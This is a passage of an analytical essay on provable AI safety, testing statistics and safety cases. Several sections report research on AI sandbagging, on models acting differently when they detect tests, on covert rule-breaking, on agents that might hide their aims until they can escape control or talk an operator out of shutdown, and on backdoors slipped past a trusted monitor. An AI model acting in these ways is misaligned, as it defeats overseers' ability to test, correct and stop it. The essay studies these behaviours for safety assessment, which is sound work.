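| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
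| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on how much remains unchecked |
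| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The island's verifier is at level 10, because its proof fits in a few lines. Its specification is at level 3, as is its world model if power engineers have audited it. A level 10 proof would be much less reassuring if the world model were a level 1 simulator that nobody understands.

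A higher-level world model isn't always more useful. The ACAS Xu properties hold whatever the surrounding world is like, which arguably puts them at level 5, but proving them establishes less about safety than a proof with a modest model of flight would. Level 4 is also limited, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They expect real systems to mix levels, for example by using strict models of the sensors and looser models of the people nearby.

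### When the world model is wrong

Let d be the highest probability that the system enters a forbidden state while the world model holds, and let e be the probability that the world model fails. Then

P(forbidden) = P(forbidden and model holds) + P(forbidden and model fails) ≤ d + e.

On the island, d is zero. For a more complicated system, suppose the verifier proves that d is at most one in a billion, and engineers estimate e at 1%. The overall bound is 1.0000001%, or about 1%. Proving that d is at most one in a trillion would hardly change this, while halving e would almost halve the bound. A seller who advertises only the one-in-a-billion figure leaves out e, which makes up almost all of the bound.

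The guarantee also weakens as the period gets longer. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A year has 17,520 half hours. If the island's model has a one in a million chance of being wrong in each half hour, it has about a 1.7% chance of being wrong at least once during the year. If the chance is one in 10,000 per half hour, the yearly chance is about 83%.

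Nobody can prove that e is small, because e depends on how well the model matches the world. Engineers have to estimate it from observations, such as records of the island's demand. The four-step argument was partly about the limits of such evidence, but here the evidence only has to cover weather and kettle use, rather than everything a general-purpose model might do.

The sum d + e is an upper limit, and the real risk may be well below it, because a failure of the model doesn't always cause harm. Suppose the battery holds 2 megawatt-hours, the generator is running at 5.5 megawatts and the wind drops, so that net demand jumps to 9 megawatts. The island would go dark after about 34 minutes. But if a monitor detects after five minutes that demand is outside the model's range, it can raise the generator to 8 megawatts and disconnect 1 megawatt of customers, which holds the battery at about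 1.7 megawatt-hours and prevents an island-wide blackout.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape and declined to be a co-author, likes the idea of such monitors but argues that they would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. His objection to the word "guarantee" is fair, but the proof is conditional, so it makes sense to add a monitor that checks whether the condition still holds.

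A harder problem is that e can depend on the planner. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a planner searching for the best plan can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The island's model assumes a battery that can always store 10 megawatt-hours. A planner that keeps saving fuel by draining and refilling the battery could reduce its capacity to 8, and operators who had always used it gently would have no record of such wear. If the planner can also text customers about cheap electricity, it can push demand above 7 megawatts. So the engineer can ignore most of what the planner knows, but she needs to know every route by which its outputs reach the world, and either model or close each one.

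### Power stations, viruses and voters

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann answers, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software lacks a certain kind of bug, but not that the lander will survive its landing. He expects any guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover only rough approximations of its behaviour, over short periods. He also expects that the most serious threats will be too complex to model, and that people won't be able to get the data needed to start such a model.

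The d + e bound already allows for the point about symbols, since e covers the gap between model and world. Dickson also describes the framework's supporters as hoping mostly for proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair to the paper, whose specifications may include probabilities of harm. Bridges became far safer without proof that any given one would stand. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. A good model with generous margins was enough for this improvement, though engineers would call the result an estimate.

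Ammann replies to the objection about data that a world model can be true without being precise. For example, a model can set an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. The island's model treats demand in this way. But wide ranges rule out useful plans. If the engineer allowed for any net demand between 0 and 15 megawatts, no setting would pass when the battery held 2 megawatt-hours, even with the generator at full power. Much of the dispute is about whether a range wide enough to be true can still be narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that it can "risible", while Ammann thinks it can in many fields, and they could both be right about different fields.

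Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the whole human body, and he notes that in 2022 a leading research group could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less. Scientists would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus into the cell. If no pair could, the virus couldn't infect anyone. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, but wrongly rejecting them is safe.

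This clever reduction covers only infection, but a sequence could instead code for a toxin that punctures cells from outside. The modelling is also far beyond current science, as Ammann accepts. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro's more practical suggestion is to let DNA-synthesis machines make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A gatekeeper can easily check a sequence against the list, but the board then has to judge the biology, and researchers have to wait for approval before making anything new.

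### Writing a specification for harm

Ammann, one of the framework's proponents, doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

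One formal approach counts an action as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose a firm wants to apply this to a model that writes letters to people in debt. The verifier would need to know what each recipient would do with the letter and without it. Nobody can predict this, so a cautious world model has to allow for every plausible reaction. Such caution made the island's proof work, but here it makes the proof useless, because someone might panic at even the kindest letter and take out a worse loan, so no letter would pass.

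A simpler substitute for harm, such as the use of threatening words, is easy to check. But a capable model trying to get debts paid may write letters that frighten people without using any. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Specifications are easier to write when the forbidden outcomes are physical or digital and the system has few ways to cause them. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains good candidates. Some controllers for aircraft and vehicles also have usable world models, and so do many programs, since the programming language's rules determine what a program does. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. For example, an engineer can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian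 looks like to a camera.

Persuasion and general management lack usable world models, because their results depend on how particular people react. Research is a mixed case. Ammann includes "R&D processes" among the good candidates, and scientists can model a laboratory's equipment and deadlines. But they run an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out, so they can't have a trustworthy model of its result in advance. Mathematics is an exception, because a program can check a finished proof.

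A commenter on Ammann's article asked what share of economically valuable work the framework could cover, and nobody has given a figure. Ammann answers the general worry about coverage by suggesting that people could build many narrow applications, one for each setting, which together would cover a wide range of uses. If so, the framework is closer to Gebru and Torres's position than it first appears, because the guarantee applies to a well-scoped system, such as the island's grid, rather than to the general-purpose model inside it.

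### Trained systems don't fully meet their objectives

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, challenge what they call the objective satisfaction assumption, the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its stated objective. Let L be the average loss over the situations a model will meet in real use, f* the best possible function, and f̂ the model that training produces. They split the gap between the two:

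L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

The optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters for its data. The estimation error arises because the data are only a sample of real situations. The approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. The optimisation error can be negative, since stopping early sometimes produces a model that does better in real use, though Maier and colleagues treat all three as non-negative. But the total can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model is as good as any function could be, which no large model is likely to achieve.

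This is a strong argument against inferring that a model is safe because its training objective was safe. It doesn't refute a proof about the finished model or its outputs. The ACAS Xu networks didn't reproduce their lookup table perfectly, but researchers could still prove properties of them. The island's planner could be badly trained and still never cause a blackout, because the verifier checks each plan without assuming that training worked.

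The critique applies more strongly to the trained parts of the framework. If engineers learn the world model from data, its errors add to e. A specification that uses a neural network to recognise "injury" inherits that network's mistakes. Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can perfectly translate what developers want into a formal objective, and this applies to hand-written specifications too. The bound d + e limits only violations of the specification. To bound harm, an engineer also has to add the probability that the system causes harm without breaking any written rule. On the island, for example, a planner could respect every battery limit but wear out the generator by changing its output every half hour.

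Maier and colleagues conclude from these premises that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control unless people limit it. Besides a nonzero error, this conclusion requires that strong optimisation turns small errors into large ones and that capable systems tend to resist correction. The error formula doesn't establish either claim.

### ARIA changes direction

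Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put the framework into practice among those its proponents describe. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to use this to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

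In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably be developed anyway. ARIA decided to spend more on tools that these AI models would use to write specifications, world models and proofs.

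In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she published as programme director in May 2026, Ammann puts the amount ARIA moved at £18 million and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, which share £22 million and will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

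The change suggests that the verifier is the fastest-advancing part of the framework. In an earlier article, Ammann reported that the share of problems AI solved on a standard test of formal mathematics rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications. ARIA's new focus is consistent with his doubt, since world models are easiest to write for software. But it doesn't settle whether he is right, because the programme still funds research on modelling physical systems and names energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as future uses.

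Dickson also objects that a proof about a DNA-synthesis machine doesn't help a hospital that can't tell whether its machine is the one in the proof. A user of an online chatbot has even less evidence of which system they are using. The revised plan treats this as an open problem. Ammann writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question, and she lists cryptographic methods and supply-chain security as possible approaches.

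### Learning a world model that a verifier can use

Writing a world model by hand is practical for an island grid but not for a busy warehouse, so researchers want AI systems to learn models that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviews methods that build verification into learning. These methods require an accurate model of the safety-relevant surroundings, fully known dynamics, or a small problem. Open-ended settings usually meet none of these conditions.

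One existing method, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model consistent with the data so far. It accepts a new way of acting only if it can certify an improvement under all of them. As the system collects more data, fewer models remain and it can accept more changes. So far the method works mainly on small problems with data already collected. Delgrange proposes extending it to systems that keep learning while they operate, but his paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments.

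In his warehouse example, a delivery robot has learned the main corridor well and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that sometimes cross it. A good verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had more data about it.

High average accuracy wouldn't solve this problem. In their survey of 163 works, Wang and colleagues warn that accurate predictions alone don't establish that a system is safe. A learned model may keep all the information needed to predict rewards but lose a detail that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. If the robot makes 10,000 trips down the main corridor and two down the shortcut, its model can be right on almost every trip and still contain no information about forklifts.

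## Testing and the amount of evidence a guarantee needs

When nobody can write a trustworthy world model, the main evidence left is the system's past behavior. Suppose the warehouse robot has made its 10,000 trips down the main corridor and its two trips down the shortcut without a collision. The corridor trips support a claim that the robot collides there on fewer than 1 trip in 3,300, but the two shortcut trips rule out only collision rates above 78%.

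### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that one trial ends in failure. If the trials are independent and p is the same in each, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester with a clean record can work out which values of p would have made that record unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For large n the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and

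p ≈ 3/n.

If n randomly chosen tests produce no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have no failures. A firm that draws 300 of its real invoices at random and finds no error in the model's output can claim an error rate below 1%. If it finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the firm would need about 470 invoices to make the same claim.

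The trials have to be independent, and testers can easily get this wrong. If 3,000 test questions consist of 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the wordings pass or fail together, then n is 100 and the limit is 3% rather than 0.1%.

Showing through testing that a system meets a strict safety target takes a very long time. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by running the system takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

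A general-purpose model that does a billion tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day at a rate of one failure in a million, and its developer would need 3 million trials without a failure to claim even that rate. To claim no more than one failure a day on average, the developer would need 3 billion. Ordinary traffic would supply that many in three days, but this would mean testing the model on customers, and somebody would have to judge all the answers. If the judge misses half of the failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. More trials also can't reveal a kind of failure that the judge never recognises.

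### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years to collect that data. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

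They concluded that developers can't prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. In a 2016 RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra added that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and that widespread deployment "will be the true test".

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. With no deaths, the limit would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports a death from September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. The robotaxi doesn't seem to have been at fault, but the human benchmark counts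 such deaths too. With one death, the limit is 1.75 per 100 million miles, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to lower it to 1.09.

Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic. It has driven enough to measure more common harms, and by its own figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have in the same areas. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes in a smaller study, but the institute's president said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

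The RAND calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quote in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo has presumably changed its software many times over those miles. Location also matters, since the robotaxis in the insurers' study crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall but 4% more often in Austin.

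### What reliability researchers found in 1993

Engineers found these limits in ordinary software long before chatbots existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure.

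The two NASA researchers looked for ways to shorten the testing time. One idea was to fix each bug as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extend the curve. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Based on the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

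Combining several versions of a program still requires long testing, because the versions may fail on the same inputs. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each version fails on one input in a million, and the majority decides. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Measuring how often two very reliable versions fail together takes as long as testing one very reliable program. Developers who use one AI model to check another should expect the same difficulty, and perhaps a worse one, since both models have probably learned from much of the same web text.

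Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure at the strict target is 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second, but it helps somewhat with the invoice processor. If the firm receives 400 invoices a month, it can replay three years of them overnight, and processing all 14,400 without an error would support a claim of fewer than one error in 4,800.

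Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that debugging has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

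Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To believe after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing that the system will probably last a million, they must have more or less believed it from the start. A developer's good history supports such a belief only weakly. If all n products made by a method have been acceptable, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one is acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten acceptable products, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is not.

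*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looks back at the earlier argument and finds its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but more of the doubt now fell on the test equipment and on the program that judges the results. The paper also complains that readers took the earlier work to set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, when the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

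Testing alone can't support the strictest guarantees even for narrow software, though its engineers can at least describe a representative sample of its inputs.

### Adding the uses that nobody tested

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose that a share q of real tasks is of some kind that the tests never included, while the tests represent the rest fairly. In the worst case, every untested task fails. The limit is then

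p ≤ (1 − q) · 3/n + q.

More testing shrinks the first term and leaves the second where it was.

| Clean tests | Limit if q = 0 | Limit if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0099% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

For the model that performs a billion tasks a day, 3 million tests without a failure give an upper bound of 1,000 failures a day if q is zero. If q is 1%, the bound is about 10 million a day, and another 3 billion tests of the same kinds would hardly lower it. Before claiming a failure rate of one in a million, a developer has to show that q is below that rate.

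This is the four-step argument in numbers. When a model's uses have not been stated, q is unknown, and test results alone give no useful limit on p. An unlisted ability adds to the problem if it matters in tasks that nobody thought to test.

The worst case is very pessimistic, though, because a model that has correctly summarised thousands of kinds of letter will probably manage an unfamiliar kind. If s is the highest failure rate that anyone can reasonably expect on the untested tasks, the last term becomes q · s, which adds only 0.01% when q and s are both 1%. But the test results can't establish s. Someone has to argue for it from knowledge of how the model works or how similar models have behaved, and such arguments have been wrong before. Few people would have guessed that training GPT-4o to write insecure code would change its answers to questions unrelated to programming. Even for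 ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

A buyer can also measure q roughly. In 300 tasks drawn at random from real use, a kind that makes up 1% of the work has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the share of work made up of kinds not yet seen can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of tasks. If a hospital sorts 10,000 logged requests into kinds and finds 120 kinds that appear only once, then about 1.2% of its next requests will be of a new kind. This estimate depends on how finely the hospital sorts the requests, and it holds only while the staff keep asking for the same kinds of things.

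The seller of an agent meant for any computer task can't count on real inputs resembling the test inputs, since customers keep finding new uses. Attackers make this worse because they search for inputs that make the model fail and then send those, so an input that is one in a billion in ordinary traffic can make up all of an attacker's traffic.

Finally, an operator can make q smaller by keeping unfamiliar tasks away from the model. The invoice processor, for example, passes invoices from unknown suppliers to a clerk. If such a filter catches 99% of the unfamiliar cases, q falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The filter again requires someone to have described the familiar cases.

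### Tests that differ from the work

A developer can test the right kinds of task and still get misleading results, because test conditions differ from those of real use. This happens in several ways with general-purpose models, and researchers have recently measured some of them.

A test measures what a model does with the prompts, tools and effort that the testers gave it, and a determined user may get more out of it. Testing is harder if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which did worse than they could under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Better prompts did not dependably bring out the hidden abilities, but further training did, and a single correct demonstration of the task was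 enough. A developer who can train the model can use this method, but a hospital that rents access to it usually can't. Researchers had put the sandbagging in these models, so the experiment doesn't show how often models do this by themselves.

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

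Models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule it had been given. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this kind of reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested.

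If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, only a tenth of the clean trials are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to 30/n. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit, and testers face Arvan's problem that endless functions fit the same results.

**Tests can be much shorter than the work an agent will do.** In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had 228 tasks, of which only 5 would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If an agent did all five without causing any harm, a tester using the exact version of the formula could rule out only harm rates above 45% for work of that length. METR designed the tasks to measure ability, not safety, but a company that wants an agent to work for a week has few other long tests to rely on.

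Testers could try to estimate the risk of long tasks from shorter ones. If 3,000 one-hour tasks go well, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1% per hour, and a 40-hour project has at most about a 4% chance of failure, provided that every hour is equally risky. That assumption is doubtful, because in the thirtieth hour an agent may be relying on a mistake it made in the second, or on notes that have grown too long for it to use properly, and one-hour tests include neither problem.

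**Updates after testing.** In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that its own evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that it had no deployment test for sycophancy. It also says it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Strictly, each update sets n back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a bad bug fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the changed program for a long time. Keeping one version fixed, as in the invoice processor's specification, avoids this problem but means going without later improvements.

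### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If running 3 billion tests is impractical, a few hundred may still show how close a model comes to failing. A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question it usually refuses may get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability. It gives testers a number for each question, while an ordinary test gives only a pass or a fail.

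Most of the risk usually comes from the few questions that are most likely to get a dangerous answer. Let Q(n) be the probability of a dangerous answer that only one question in n exceeds. The researchers found that −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one question in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. Two more drops of a quarter, at n = 10,000 and n = 100,000, take it to 3.9, which corresponds to a forecast that one question in 100,000 will get a dangerous answer more than 2% of the time. A test with 1,000 questions would probably not include such a question.

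To check the method, the researchers had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. In most of these tests, they defined failure as producing one particular sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, because they could then read its probability directly from the model.

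The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. When the team forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten. But the average error over all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts that missed must often have been off by a factor of thousands. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key ingredient anywhere in the text. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether at least one question would produce the ingredient more than half the time.

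Errors of this size are tolerable when deciding which weakness to fix first, but not when guaranteeing safety. If a forecast of 100 harmful answers a day may be off by a factor of ten, the true number could be as low as 10 or as high as 1,000. Jones and colleagues also point out that the total risk can be high even when no single question is very risky. If 100,000 people each ask a question with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets one.

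They checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and they assumed that real questions come from the same source as the test questions, which sets q to zero in the terms used above. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that such forecasts can be far too low when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested, with failure defined as a response that begins with an offensive word. The paper proposes training models so that their riskiest cases follow a predictable curve. In two small test settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, and it also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts. The idea is attractive because a developer who can't make a model perfectly safe might at least make its failures easier to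 predict. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

Other work reduces the number of samples needed to measure a rare failure on a question the tester already has. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The tester draws answers from an unsafe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, and weights each answer by how much less likely the real model is to give it. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates of about that size from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than sampling the real model directly would need.

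*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tester can define six levels of increasing danger, and one case in ten at each level goes on to the next, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but the tester never has to estimate a probability below one in ten. The paper also proposes a way of scoring such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work. All of these methods raise the effective n for inputs that somebody has thought of, but none of them lowers q.

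### Agents that may be unsafe to test

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in Science, that some agents might be impossible to test. They focus on long-term planning agents, which choose the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period, and particularly on future ones that plan better than people do. If testers give such an agent a real chance to escape human control, the test itself could cause a disaster. If they don't, a capable agent may recognise that it has no such chance and behave well until it does, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. The article concludes that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and should control the resources needed to build them.

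This is a good argument about the agents it describes, but it relies on two things that vary between systems. First, the agent has to be able to tell a test from real use, and the 2025 results suggest that models could do this fairly well but not perfectly. Second, it has to have a goal that it would serve better by escaping control. Cohen and colleagues give reasons to expect this of an agent that plans to maximise its reward over the long term, but that doesn't mean every general-purpose model is such an agent.

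One reply is to test the safeguards rather than the agent's intentions. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 was trying to slip backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker could later use, into programs it wrote. A weaker, trusted model, GPT-3.5, checked the work, and people could inspect a small part of it. The researchers played the attacker, had GPT-4 write the best-hidden backdoors they could devise, and measured how many got past the checks. Evaluation awareness affects this kind of test little, because the test doesn't rely on the model behaving naturally. The test is also safe, because nobody has to run the programs on a real server.

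The result depends on how good the attacks are, because any method that the deployed agent finds but the researchers never tried belongs to the untested share. Skilled people can probably think of most of the methods a present model could find, although this becomes less certain as models improve. The reply is much weaker for an agent that plans better than its testers, which is the case that worries Cohen and colleagues. An operator can still test equipment that doesn't depend on the agent. If she presses an off switch 3,000 times without a failure, she can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand presses, but those trials don't cover the case where the agent persuades her not to press it.

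## Making and reviewing a safety case

Developers of general-purpose AI models now offer safety cases in place of a guarantee. A safety case explains why the evidence about a system shows that it is safe. For example, if an off switch works 3,000 times in a row, someone still has to explain why the switch makes the agent safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. At OpenAI, every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

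*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or anything else that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. A safety case also needs to state the setting in which the system will run, because an agent that is safe on an isolated computer may be dangerous on a bank's network.

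People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't break into a bank, and cites as evidence that it failed 40 hacking exercises. The claim follows only if any model that could break into a bank would have solved at least one of the exercises, and if the testers got the model's best effort. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template, which gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two.

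### A draft for an office agent

Suppose an engineering firm wants to give its office staff an agent that can do any task on their computers. The firm's safety officer drafts a case about one harm, a leak of customer records.

| Part | Draft | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 200 staff use one fixed model version for six months. The agent can read an employee's files, but can send an email only after the employee approves it. | System settings and the supplier's contract |
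| Main claim | The chance that the agent leaks customer records in those six months is below 1%. | Claims A to D |
| Claim A | The firm has listed every way in which the agent could cause a leak. | A workshop that found 12 ways, and reports of incidents elsewhere |
| Claim B | The agent is unable to carry out 3 of the 12. | Tests in which it tried and failed |
| Claim C | Controls block the other 9. | System settings, and testers' attempts to get past the controls |
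| Claim D | The model, the controls and the way staff use the agent will stay the same for six months. | Logs and monthly checks |

The argument is that any leak would have to happen in one of the listed ways, and each of those is either impossible or blocked.

Unknown functions enter at claim A. The people in the workshop can list only the ways they think of, and if there is a thirteenth, claims B, C and D can all be true while the main claim is false. In numbers, let p_i be the chance of a leak by the i-th way on the list and u the chance of a leak by a way that isn't on it. Then

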